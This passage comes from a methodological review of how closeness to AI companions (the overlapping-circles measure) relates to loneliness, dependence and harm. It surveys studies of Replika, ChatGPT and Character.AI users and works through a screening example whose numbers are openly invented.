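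The Replika users surveyed felt closer to Replika than to anyone or anything else they were asked about, except a close family member. They also rated Replika above a close friend for satisfaction with the relationship and for being able to count on the other when things go wrong. Those who saw their Replika as a romantic partner felt closer to it than those who saw it as a friend.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that these users may be more reclusive than most people. The users felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. A companion can score higher than a close friend because the user feels very close to the companion or because the user feels fairly distant from the friend, and the tester has to look at the friend's score to know which.

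Users of general assistants seem to rank them lower than companion users rank their companions. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), ChatGPT users in a similar study consistently placed the assistant below all their human relationships. Manoli and colleagues asked heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT which pair of circles showed how connected they were to the chatbot. Replika users averaged 4.87 and ChatGPT users 3.47, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Even so, some ChatGPT users will have chosen more overlap than some Replika users.

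The Replika users in that survey were also more depressed than the other group. They were somewhat lonelier too, but this difference was no longer significant after Manoli and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. A comparison between two products can't show whether the users with the most overlap are the ones who are depressed. The two groups also differed in income, education and age, and depressed people may be more likely to choose Replika.

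### Togetherness and mutual benefit

Banks developed a questionnaire on machine companionship and gave it, along with the circles, to the 467 adults whom Sahandi and Banks later sorted into five groups. The participants had to paste in two conversations to show that they had an AI companion. They talked to it for an average of 5.5 hours a week.

The finished questionnaire has 12 statements about a person's connection with their companion. Five are about "connective coordination", the sense of being together and paying attention to one another, such as the statement that the connection "involves just being in each other's presence". The other seven, which include "makes me better", are about "eudaimonic exchange", a give-and-take that people find meaningful and good for them.

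Together, coordination and exchange accounted for 45% of the variation in overlap, which is high for a measure consisting of a single question about circles. Coordination mattered more. Among people with the same exchange score, those one standard deviation higher on coordination tended to score about half a standard deviation higher on overlap. The equivalent difference for exchange was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

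This does not quite fit self-expansion theory, because the statements closest to the idea of growth, such as "makes me better", belong to the weaker predictor. The mismatch deserves little weight, though, because people who score high on coordination usually score high on exchange too (the correlation is 0.70), which makes their effects hard to separate. One of the coordination statements also describes the connection as "a strong bond", which nearly repeats the circle question in words.

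Banks then looked at whether people with more companionship felt less connected and lonelier, as they should if companions displaced human relationships. People with higher coordination scores tended to feel closer to others and more cared for, a need called relatedness. Exchange added almost nothing to that link. Coordination and exchange together explained under 2% of the variation in loneliness.

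Banks repeated the survey with 249 other people, and most of the patterns held. However, relatedness was associated with exchange as well as coordination, and loneliness was associated with neither. Banks cautions that the links between overlap and the two kinds of companionship may be unstable. The association between overlap and closeness is probably reliable, but a tester shouldn't rely on the exact figures.

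### Five groups of users

Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis to form their five groups from the answers to the first survey. This method assumes that a sample contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. It estimates those typical answers and how likely each person is to belong to each group. Researchers repeat the analysis with different numbers of groups and choose a number that fits the data well and produces groups they can interpret.

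Sahandi and Banks grouped people by their overlap, coordination and exchange scores, how much they thought their AI could feel, and how much its usefulness motivated them. They tried one to nine groups. Six fit best on one measure, but the sixth only split existing groups, so they settled on five. They estimate that about 8% of people are in the wrong group.

The table gives each group's average scores on scales of 1 to 7.

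| Group | Share of sample | Overlap | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

Relatedness rises with overlap from each group to the next, and group membership accounts for 34% of the variation in relatedness. Loneliness does not rise or fall steadily with overlap. The neutral group has more overlap than the disengaged group but is lonelier on average. Loneliness differed significantly between only three of the ten pairs of groups. The intimate-bonded group was less lonely than the objectified and neutral groups, and the intimate-casual group was less lonely than the neutral group.

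An alarm based on overlap scores would first flag the intimate-bonded group, whose members were the least lonely and felt the most cared for. Lowering the threshold to 4 would also flag much of the intimate-casual group. Together, the two groups make up 42% of the sample, so the alarm would flag a large share of users without any evidence that they were worse off than the rest.

The result is weaker evidence for the benefits of merging than it may look. Overlap was only one of the five measures that defined the groups, so the most merged group's low loneliness might have more to do with another measure, such as finding the exchanges meaningful. The study also uses the same people as Banks's, so it doesn't independently confirm those findings. In Banks's second sample, loneliness had no link with either kind of companionship, so the differences in loneliness between these groups might not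 appear in another sample.

The most merged group was also the most motivated by usefulness, averaging 6.95 out of 7, so people who say they use an AI because it is practical may still have merged with it. The way people describe their AI is also a poor guide to overlap. In the group with no overlap, 28% described it as a friend, romantic partner, spouse or sibling, compared with 65% in the most merged group.

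### Closeness to an AI and to a person

Surveys of people who already have an AI companion can't show how an AI compares with a person under equal conditions, because these users chose their companion and kept it. Two experiments made that comparison with strangers.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) recruited 492 students in Germany for an online exchange lasting about 15 minutes. Participants answered a series of questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some got small-talk questions and others got personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The partner's answers were written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2, a Google language model playing fictional students. At the end, participants chose from nine pairs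 of circles, so their scores aren't comparable with those on the seven-pair scale.

| Type of talk (all told the partner was human) | Answers written by a person | Answers written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |

With personal questions, participants felt significantly closer to the AI. With small talk, the difference was reversed but not significant. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more.

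Other students answered the personal questions after being told their partner was an AI. They felt less close than those told it was a person, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17, and they wrote shorter answers. Their closeness still rose by about one pair of circles during the exchange. According to the paper's full title, AI does better "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for "only" is weak because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant.

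In the other experiment, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025, *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*) told German and Canadian participants that an algorithm had matched them with either a person or an AI. Everyone read ChatGPT's answers to ten personal questions. The 307 people in the final analysis felt about equally close to their match whether they had been told it was a person or an AI. How much they liked the answers predicted closeness, but their loneliness, age and attitudes to AI did not.

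That experiment is a weak test of the AI label's effect. Szczuka and colleagues dropped 192 of the 543 people they recruited because they misremembered or misunderstood what their match was, and the people who remained may not be typical. The researchers also adjusted the comparison for how much people liked the answers, which would have removed part of the label's effect if the label made the answers less likeable. Kleinert and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence, and it suggests that knowing a partner is an AI reduces closeness a little but doesn't prevent it.

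The scores moved easily, which is the most important result for anyone hoping to use the circles as a test for harm. Reading pre-written answers for fifteen minutes was enough to raise the scores by a whole step, and the students are unlikely to have lost any independence in that time. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health problems, who might have reacted differently.

### Why low loneliness doesn't rule out harm

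Overlap scores vary as a measure of closeness should. They rise as people get to know a chatbot, are higher for companions than for assistants, and are associated with a sense of togetherness. But none of these studies shows that the scores measure harm, and most could not have shown it.

One reason is that the loneliness measure doesn't distinguish between disconnection from people and disconnection from the AI, as Sahandi and Banks acknowledge. The questions in Banks's data covered how often people had recently lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. Colin talks to his companion all day, so he could truthfully answer that he never lacks companionship, even though he has stopped seeing his friends. A low loneliness score might be part of the problem for someone who has replaced human contact with a companion.

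The relatedness questions have a different weakness. Users reported how far talking to the AI had influenced feelings such as being "close and connected" with others, and people who love their companion are likely to credit it with good effects whether or not it has had them. A tester would learn more by asking how often someone saw other people last month.

Banks included no scale of dependence and no measure of whether people could still make decisions alone. The closest available evidence is the modest correlation between overlap and chatbot dependence among the students in *Beyond Overlap*. This is a reason to take possible harm seriously, but many people could still have high overlap and little dependence.

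The samples may also have missed the users who were worst off. About three-quarters of the companions in Banks's first survey were general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only a fifth came from dedicated companion apps. Coordination scores didn't differ between these kinds of product, so the imbalance may matter less than it seems, but harm might still be more common on companion apps. The survey also included only current users, so it would have missed anyone who had become dependent, suffered for it and deleted the app.

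Another problem is that the surveys of established users questioned people only once, whereas Kirk and colleagues collected overlap ratings every week in the UK trial. The low loneliness of the most merged users may therefore have come before the merging, since people with plenty of friends may find it easier to enjoy a companion without coming to rely on it.

Finally, an average can hide a few people in serious trouble. Suppose that 27 of the 30 or so people in the intimate-bonded group were like Ruth and averaged 2.4 for loneliness, while the other three were very lonely and averaged 4.7. The group's average would still be 2.63. Colin, who can't buy a coat without asking, could be one of those three, or he could be among the 27 and not feel lonely at all.

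## Choosing an independent measure of harm

To find out whether high overlap indicates harm, a tester needs to compare the circles with a separate measure of harm. Loneliness isn't enough by itself, since Colin may not be lonely at all. The comparison is also informative only if a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. Many questionnaires on AI dependence don't meet this condition because they include questions about how close the user feels to the AI.

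### Closeness inside dependence scales

Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions or other chatbots. Four of the six statements in their dependence scale describe problems: failing to cut down, feeling irritable or anxious without access, struggling to control use despite knowing it does harm, and sometimes putting the companion before real people. The other two are closer to what the circles measure. One describes feeling that the companion truly understands the user as a person, and the other describes having a special attachment to it and increasingly needing it in order to stay emotionally stable.

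Ruth would agree that her companion understands her. She would find the statement about attachment hard to answer, because she is attached to her companion but doesn't need it to stay stable. Anyone who chooses heavily overlapping circles will probably agree with at least one of these statements, whether or not the relationship harms them. Part of any correlation between the circles and the total score would therefore exist even if none of the relationships were harmful.

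The built-in part of the correlation can be large. Suppose that the two closeness items each correlate at 0.6 with the circles, and that the four harm items are uncorrelated with both the circles and the closeness items. If items of the same kind correlate at 0.6 with each other, the six-item total will still correlate at about 0.32 with the circles. A researcher could report this as evidence that merging is harmful, although the correlation comes entirely from the closeness items. The measured correlation between the IAIS scale's overlap picture and chatbot dependence was 0.36. Some of it may reflect harm, but researchers can't tell how much from a total score.

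Liu, Shih and colleagues found that people who saw their companion as more human-like scored higher on dependence, with a correlation of 0.56. But the human-likeness scale includes items on whether the companion understands the user's emotions and subtle meanings, and the dependence scale includes one on whether it really understands the user. Liu, Shih and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities in meaning may have inflated the correlation.

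Factor analysis may not reveal the problem. When the researchers separated the three items about lost control and distress from the three about the relationship, the two sets of items correlated at 0.9998, making them statistically almost indistinguishable. Closeness and lost control may really rise together in these users, or people may have given similar answers to all the items because they answered dozens of similar questions in one sitting, all on the same seven-point scale.

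Other scales have similar faults. Dagnino and colleagues describe one that combined statements about using ChatGPT involuntarily with the statement that it is "like an intimate friend". Another study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Of the six studies that set out to examine emotional dependence, four used questionnaires that measured compulsive use instead, and only one clearly measured emotional dependence.

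Before using any of these scales, a tester should read every item and ask whether Ruth would agree with it. If she would, the item belongs in a separate closeness score. The tester can then check whether the circles still correlate with the remaining items.

### What the available scales measure

Yang and Oshio (2025) based their Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale on attachment theory. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on research on problematic internet use and interviews with 31 students who considered themselves highly dependent on AI. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026), presented at a psychology convention in May, introduces a shorter scale. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) uses an existing eight-item scale that covers everyday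 decisions as well as emotional support.

| Scale | What it measures | Who was tested | Clinical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, 7 items | Anxiety (wanting more affection from AI) and avoidance (discomfort with being close to it) | 242 Chinese adults, average age 24 | None |
| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale, 5 items | Emotional dependence, as distinct from task use and time spent | 5,855 people at different stages of school | None given |
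| Conversational AI Dependence Scale, 20 items | Lack of control, withdrawal symptoms, improved mood and negative impact | Chinese college students, in samples of 547 to 1,081 | None |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, 8 items | Reliance for information, emotional support and decisions | 395 Chinese adults | None; a high score is not evidence of harm |
| Liu, Shih and colleagues' composite, 6 items | Loss of control, distress without access, conflict with human contact, and closeness | 666 Chinese adults | None; the researchers rule out using it for diagnosis |

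Without a threshold, a score can rank users but can't show which need help. Four of the five scales have also been tested here only on people in China, so their typical scores may not apply elsewhere.

Yang and Oshio's anxiety items include wishing that the AI's feelings were as strong as one's own and needing its affection to feel accepted. People with higher anxiety scores had somewhat lower self-esteem, with a correlation of −0.24. But Colin might score low on anxiety because his companion approves of him without being asked. A low avoidance score only means that someone is comfortable opening up to AI, which is another measure of closeness. The researchers also tested items about worrying that one might become dependent on AI, but dropped them after a factor analysis. The scale can assess what Yang described to Waseda University as "emotional tendencies toward AI", but it doesn't measure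 harm.

When 108 people took the scale again a month later, their scores on each subscale correlated at 0.69 with their earlier ones. Even if nobody's feelings had changed, about a third of people would have scored more than one point higher or lower on the seven-point anxiety scale. A small change in one user's score is therefore weak evidence that the user's feelings have changed.

The researchers' pilot study examined whether AI serves as a secure base, which could separate Ruth from Colin. It reports that 75% of 56 participants used AI in this way, but their answers don't support that figure. Nine people said they would want to tell AI first about an achievement and 22 said they could always count on it, so the total is at most 31 people, or 55%.

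Chen and colleagues' scale is probably the best of the five for comparison with the circles. Their first draft had five items on virtual intimacy, but the final version has no such subscale, so it should be less circular. The subscale on improved mood is still a problem, because feeling better after a conversation isn't a harm, and Ruth would say that she feels better. The subscales on withdrawal symptoms and negative impact had the closest links with poor sleep, distress and low well-being. A tester could use those two alone, after checking that they work for companion users, since most of the students in the study used AI for things such as finding information, writing and translation.

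Harm items can also be circular when two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that students with higher dependence scores had more difficulties with friends, family and study, but the dependence questionnaire's negative-impact items already describe conflict with relationships and other activities. The link with insomnia is more informative because the insomnia questionnaire covers only sleep and how people feel during the day.

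Wei and colleagues recommend their five-item scale for screening, and it is short enough to use repeatedly. Using it to measure harm could be circular, depending on how its items describe emotional dependence. The eight-item scale includes questions about decisions, which is relevant to Colin, but Shen, Liu and Yan interpret a high score only as heavy reliance. A person can rely on a chatbot for good reasons and still function well.

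### From Replika to Character.AI

Some of the first evidence of harm came from users' own accounts. In 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a qualitative analysis of harms associated with emotional dependence on Replika. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises early Replika research and reports that some users saw their chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs and felt an obligation towards it. This sense of obligation resembles that of Minuchin's enmeshed child. Scales borrowed from research on gaming or social media are unlikely to measure it, because people don't feel responsible for a game's emotions. A tester could ask whether the user has ever continued a conversation only because they thought the companion would be upset if they left.

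These accounts are now mainly of historical interest because they concern older software and can't show how common harm is. To find that out, researchers have to ask a large group of users the same questions, including users who are doing well.

Zhang and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated conversations. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

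People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used it equally intensively. The coefficient, which is the difference in well-being with the other factors in the analysis held equal, was −0.48. The result was similar when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship (−0.32) or from the share of their donated conversations that involved it (−0.27), so the association probably isn't just due to how one question was worded.

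More intense use, by contrast, was associated with higher well-being overall. Among people with other main purposes, well-being rose with intensity (0.30 for each standard deviation), while among companionship users it stayed flat (−0.01). This difference is why the abstract reports a stronger negative association with companionship among intensive users, even though companionship users did not report lower well-being the more they used the app.

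Disclosure has a clearer connection with low well-being. Among companionship users, each standard deviation of willingness to disclose was associated with well-being about 0.30 lower, compared with 0.08 higher among other users. Stanford University (2026) calls this striking because opening up to other people usually has the opposite effect. But the pattern was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions. Disclosure may also be a sign of distress rather than a cause. Of the donated conversations with a lot of disclosure, 61% touched on emotional distress and 18% on suicidal thoughts. People with such thoughts were probably unhappy before they told a chatbot about them.

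People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship and more willing to disclose things to it. They also had lower well-being, and using the chatbot for companionship did not measurably offset this. This is evidence against the idea that companions can replace a missing social network, but people were surveyed only once, so those who felt worst may have been the most likely to look for a companion.

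News summaries of the study overstate its results. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect that a single survey can't show. Stanford University reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. But in Zhang and colleagues' regression, intense use was associated with higher well-being, and more strongly for people with small networks (about 0.36) than large ones (about 0.14). A tester shouldn't cite this study as evidence that heavy use harms isolated people.

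A problem with the measure of intensity is that a high score reflects attachment as well as use. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* lists the measure's seven items, and only one is about time spent. Others are about being proud to use chatbots, feeling out of touch without them, and being sorry if they disappeared. Participants who donated conversations also had lower well-being and were more willing to disclose than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for who donated, but people still chose which conversations to share.

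Zhang and colleagues' study shows that the purpose of use matters for well-being, but not whether merging does. They didn't measure overlap or whether people could make decisions without a chatbot.

### Dependent users who aren't lonely

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. It adapted a scale of problematic internet use, which covers problems such as losing control and feeling bad without access. It then sorted users into seven profiles. The table shows how many standard deviations each profile was from the average of all users.

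| Profile | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | +0.68 | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | +0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| AI-wary light | 12% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Disengaged light | 8% | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.56 |
| Lonely light | 15% | +0.05 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | −0.27 | +0.68 | +0.59 |
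| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | −0.52 | +0.70 | +0.14 |

The "fulfilled dependent" users scored highest on problematic use and had the longest sessions, but they were less lonely than average. They had adequate social connections and said the chatbot had improved their interactions with people. The "lonely moderate" users had nearly the same level of problematic use, but were much lonelier and tended to prefer chatbots to humans.

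The fulfilled dependent users would seem fine if a tester measured harm by loneliness, but worse off than anyone else if the tester measured it by problematic use. The study can't show which measure is right, because "fulfilled" describes how these users said they felt, and nobody tested whether they could manage without the chatbot. Some may be enthusiasts, like a keen gamer with plenty of friends. Others may be like Colin, who is content partly because he no longer has to decide anything alone.

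The profiles also aren't distinct enough to use on individuals. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, and is high when people resemble others in their own group more than people in the nearest other group. The average here was −0.04, so users on average fitted a neighbouring profile about as well as their own. The profiles help show that problematic use and loneliness don't always occur together, but a clinician shouldn't use them to label someone a fulfilled dependent user.

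### Why hours of use are a weak stand-in

Companies can measure hours of use easily, and logged hours are hard for users to misreport. But in Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey, loneliness correlated only weakly with session length (0.10) and not significantly with how often people used a chatbot. In Yang and Oshio's study, anxious attachment to AI had no relationship with how often people used it (−0.03).

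Hours of use are more closely related to dependence. Session length correlated at 0.30 with problematic use, which leaves 91% of the variation unexplained. Chen and colleagues also found that students who used AI more tended to score higher on their dependence scale. The lonely moderate users had shorter sessions than average despite their high scores for problematic use, so a limit on session length would miss many of them. It would instead flag people like the housebound user who talks to a companion all day because visitors are rare.

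Knowing what the time with a companion replaced is more useful than knowing the total. An hour on a train replaces very little, while an hour at three in the morning replaces sleep. A tester with access to usage records can look at the time of day and any cancelled plans.

### Outcomes worth measuring

A tester should measure all four harms in the working definition, and at least one measure should not depend on the user's own report. When the same person rates both closeness and harm, a tendency to agree with statements or a bad mood that day can make the two seem related. Almost all the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed relied on questionnaires, and only one used an observation rubric.

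| Outcome | What to ask | What to check without relying on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | A standard questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and another on sleep | Sleep times from a phone or watch |
| Control | Whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and whether they continue despite knowing it does harm | App records for a week in which they set their own limit |
| Human contact | How many friends and relatives they can talk to about private matters, and whom they saw last week | A friend's account, or call and message records |
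| Independent judgement | Which decisions they made last week without the companion, and what went wrong when they followed its advice | A decision task without the companion |

The questions on distress shouldn't mention AI, so that the answers don't depend on how people feel about their companion. The tester also needs to ask how long the distress has lasted, since grief after a company changes someone's companion can be severe without being a sign of unhealthy merging.

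The best test of control is a limit that the user chooses. Colin might plan to use his companion only after 6 p.m. for a week, and the app's records would show whether he kept to it. A user who misses the limit once has probably had a difficult day, but one who wants to keep to it and fails every day has a problem with control, even if they use the companion for only a few minutes. The companion's design can also affect the result, because some users may stay only when the companion makes it hard to say goodbye.

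To measure human contact, a tester should ask users for numbers and names rather than feelings. Zhang and colleagues asked how many friends and how many relatives people felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. This number changes slowly, so a tester should also ask whom the user saw or called in the past week. Christoforakos and colleagues recorded how long Replika users spent on their main messaging app. This is a reasonable check if users agree to it. A low count matters more if it has fallen since the person began using the companion.

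Independent judgement is the hardest of the four to measure and the most important for Colin. Dagnino and colleagues found converging evidence that heavy cognitive reliance on AI goes with weaker skills, and with worse performance when AI is unavailable. Much of that research concerns students, but it suggests that a task without AI can reveal something a questionnaire can't. For a companion user, the task might work as follows:

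1. The user lists three small decisions they have to make that week, such as whether to accept an invitation.
2. They spend twenty minutes without their phone and write down what they will do and why.
3. Someone who hasn't seen their overlap score rates whether they reached a decision and gave a reason of their own.
4. A week later, the tester finds out whether they acted on each decision and, if they changed their mind, who or what persuaded them.

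The rater shouldn't judge whether the decisions were wise, since Ruth is entitled to make bad ones. Asking for advice isn't a failure in itself either. The rater should record a failure only when the user couldn't make a decision or carry it out. Some people are indecisive with or without a companion, so researchers would need to give the same task to similar people who don't use one. They would also need to check whether two raters agree. Until they have done both, the result can justify further questions but not a diagnosis.

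The task mostly measures the loss of an independent position, so the tester should record separately what that loss has cost the user.

Researchers who study large groups can also use social media data. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined users' own perspectives with quasi-experiments (comparisons of groups without random assignment) on social media data. People still choose what to post, but they aren't posting in answer to a question about their companion.

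Researchers shouldn't add the four outcomes together. A total would hide the difference between someone who sleeps badly and someone who can't make everyday decisions, and they need different help. As with the composite scales, one kind of item could also produce the whole correlation. Researchers should test whether overlap is associated with each outcome separately, among people with similar levels of loneliness and depression. If overlap correlates with a total dependence score but not with broken limits, lost contacts or failed decisions, the overlap and dependence measures are probably both measuring closeness.

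A clinic with half an hour could ask the two questions about control, count recent contacts, and set the decision task for the following week. Ruth would probably name several friends and come back with three decisions, including one that went against her companion's advice. Colin might report no distress but come back without having written down any decisions.

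## Setting a cut-off and deciding what a high score should lead to

A tester who has an independent measure of harm can check how well a merging score identifies the users who need help. None of the studies described so far reports how many harmed users an overlap cut-off would identify, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people use a companion app, and a careful assessment finds that the relationship is harming 500 of them. A tester gives everyone the circles and flags those who choose the sixth or seventh pair. This cut-off flags 60% of the harmed users (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the unharmed users unflagged (its specificity).

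| | Harmed | Unharmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,425 | 1,725 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,075 | 8,275 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are harmed. Here it is 300 out of 1,725, or about 17%, so roughly five in six flagged users are unharmed. Unharmed users outnumber harmed ones by 19 to 1, so the 15% of unharmed users who are flagged outnumber the 60% of harmed users who are. A flag is still informative, because a user picked at random has only a 5% chance of being harmed.

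The predictive value therefore depends on how common harm is among the people tested. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 63% in a clinic where companions are harming 30% of the patients who use them, and 80% in a study that recruited equal numbers of harmed and unharmed people. Readers should recalculate a reported predictive value for the share of harmed users they expect to meet.

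### Moving the cut-off

With a lower cut-off, the test misses fewer harmed users but produces more false alarms. The table continues the invented example.

| Lowest score flagged | Harmed users flagged | Unharmed users flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 (20%) | 380 (4%) | 21% |
| 6 | 300 (60%) | 1,425 (15%) | 17% |
| 5 | 400 (80%) | 3,325 (35%) | 11% |
| 4 | 450 (90%) | 5,225 (55%) | 8% |
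| 3 | 475 (95%) | 7,125 (75%) | 6% |
| 2 | 490 (98%) | 8,550 (90%) | 5% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the percentage of harmed users flagged against the percentage of unharmed users flagged, with one point for each cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmed user scores higher than a randomly chosen unharmed one, with ties counted as half. The area is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Even with an area of about 0.79, no cut-off in this example gives a predictive value much above 20%.

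Researchers often choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the example, cut-offs of 5 and 6 tie on this measure. Lowering the cut-off from 6 to 5 identifies 100 more harmed users but also flags 1,900 more unharmed ones, or 19 false alarms for each extra harmed user found. If a flag leads to a message that people can dismiss, the lower cut-off may be worth it. If it leads to a half-hour interview, the extra false alarms alone would take 950 hours. The tester therefore has to decide what a flag will lead to before choosing the cut-off.

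Real estimates of sensitivity will also be rough, because harmed users are scarce. A survey of 400 users might include only 20 of them. If the cut-off flagged 12 of the 20, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. A cut-off also tends to look best in the sample that researchers used to choose it, so they should test it again on new people. They also need to assess harm in unflagged users, or at least in a random sample of them, to find out how many harmed users the cut-off missed.

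### Adding a measure of loss of self

Ruth and Colin both choose the sixth pair of circles, so the tester flags both. A second scale might separate them. Suppose the tester also has a scale for loss of self, perhaps made from the reworded fusion items, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose too that the two scales' errors are independent, so the second scale is no more likely to miss a harmed user if the circles missed that user, and no more likely to flag an unharmed user if the circles did.

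The tester needs to give the second scale only to the 1,725 people the circles flagged. It flags 210 (70%) of the 300 harmed users among them and about 143 (10%) of the 1,425 unharmed ones, so the predictive value rises from 17% to about 60%.

But the two-step test misses 290 of the 500 harmed users. A user it does not flag has a 3% chance of being harmed, compared with 5% before the test, so a low score does not rule out harm. Some of the users it misses may be harmed without having merged with their AI companion. Flagging anyone who scores high on either scale would find 440 harmed users, but it would also flag about 2,233 unharmed ones and bring the predictive value back down to 16%.

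The two-step test's predictive value falls quickly as harm becomes rarer. If 100 users in 10,000 are harmed, the test flags 42 of them and about 149 others, so its predictive value is 22%. If the rate of harm were 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for heightened attachment among weekly ChatGPT users, only about 4% of the people whom both scales flagged would be harmed.

The errors probably aren't independent either. Both scales rely on what people say about themselves, and someone who tends to give strong answers may score high on both without being harmed. If the second scale flagged 30% of the unharmed users whom the circles flagged, rather than 10%, it would leave about 428 false alarms, and the predictive value would be 33%. Related errors among harmed users raise the predictive value, because those whom the circles flag are then more likely to be flagged by the second scale too. A tester can't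 tell which effect is larger without giving both scales to the same people and checking them for harm. Using the decision task, or another measure that isn't a questionnaire, as the second stage should make the errors less alike.

### Does the score add anything?

A company already knows how many hours people spend on its app, and it can measure loneliness and attachment anxiety (worry about being rejected or abandoned) with a few questions. If these three measures identify harmed users as well as the overlapping-circles question does, the company has no reason to ask it.

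To find out whether measuring overlap improves the prediction of harm, researchers can fit one statistical model that uses loneliness, hours of use and attachment anxiety, and another that also includes overlap. They then apply both to people whose answers they didn't use to build the models. Suppose a service can afford to interview 500 people, and the 500 whom the first model ranks highest include 150 harmed users. If the second model's top 500 include 155, measuring overlap has added almost nothing. If they include 200, it is clearly worth a minute of each user's time. This comparison is more informative than a statistically significant link between overlap and harm, since in a large sample even an improvement too small to be useful can be significant. Researchers should test loss of self in the same way, and it seems more likely to improve the prediction.

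Differences in loneliness may also make the link between overlap and harm look weaker than it is, since the most merged users in Sahandi and Banks's survey were the least lonely. A statistical model can adjust for this by estimating how risk varies with overlap among equally lonely users. The estimate can't establish whether merging caused the harm, but a tester who only wants to find harmed users doesn't need to know that.

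*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026), a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, gives some evidence that measuring dependence adds information beyond frequency of use. The 168 people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than the others, by 1.2 points on a three-question scale after adjusting for their circumstances. The difference was larger among people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on. The survey also measured users' emotional dependence, defined as reliance that brings emotional disruption or reduced control. Among users, each additional point on the dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, after controlling for frequency of use and human contact.

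So a tester who asked these people only whether they used AI for company would have seen a reassuring pattern and missed the less reassuring one within it. The survey took place at a single time, so lonelier people may simply become more dependent. Its participants also weren't a random sample, and it didn't measure overlap.

### Whether a 6 means the same to everyone

Using a single cut-off assumes that people with the same relationship choose the same circles. Suppose people in one country choose circles one step higher than people elsewhere for an identical relationship. In the invented example, a cut-off of 6 would then work there like a cut-off of 5 elsewhere, flagging 35% of unharmed users instead of 15%. The extra false alarms would come entirely from how people there interpret the circles.

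For scales with several items, researchers can test for this with a method called measurement invariance, which fits the same factor model in each group and adds stricter conditions one at a time:

1. The same items belong together in both groups.
2. Each item is equally strongly related to what the scale measures.
3. People with the same underlying level give the same answer to each item, on average.

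Comparing averages or using the same cut-off requires all three conditions. A reworded item such as "I find everyday decisions hard when I can't ask my companion" could fail the third condition with teenagers. A 14-year-old makes fewer decisions alone than an adult, and may find them hard for reasons unrelated to AI.

The test can't be run on a single question like the circles, so they need other checks. Testers can ask people in each group to explain their choice aloud, or have everyone rate the same short description of a fictional friendship. If teenagers consistently give the fictional friends a 6 and adults give them a 4, the two groups are reading the diagrams differently. Ratings of a stranger and of the closest person in someone's life serve a similar purpose.

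Culture could matter a great deal here. Where people have a more interdependent idea of the self, seeing their relationships and duties as part of who they are, heavily overlapping circles might describe an ordinary good relationship. Not every score will necessarily be higher, because people may include their family in the self but not a chatbot.

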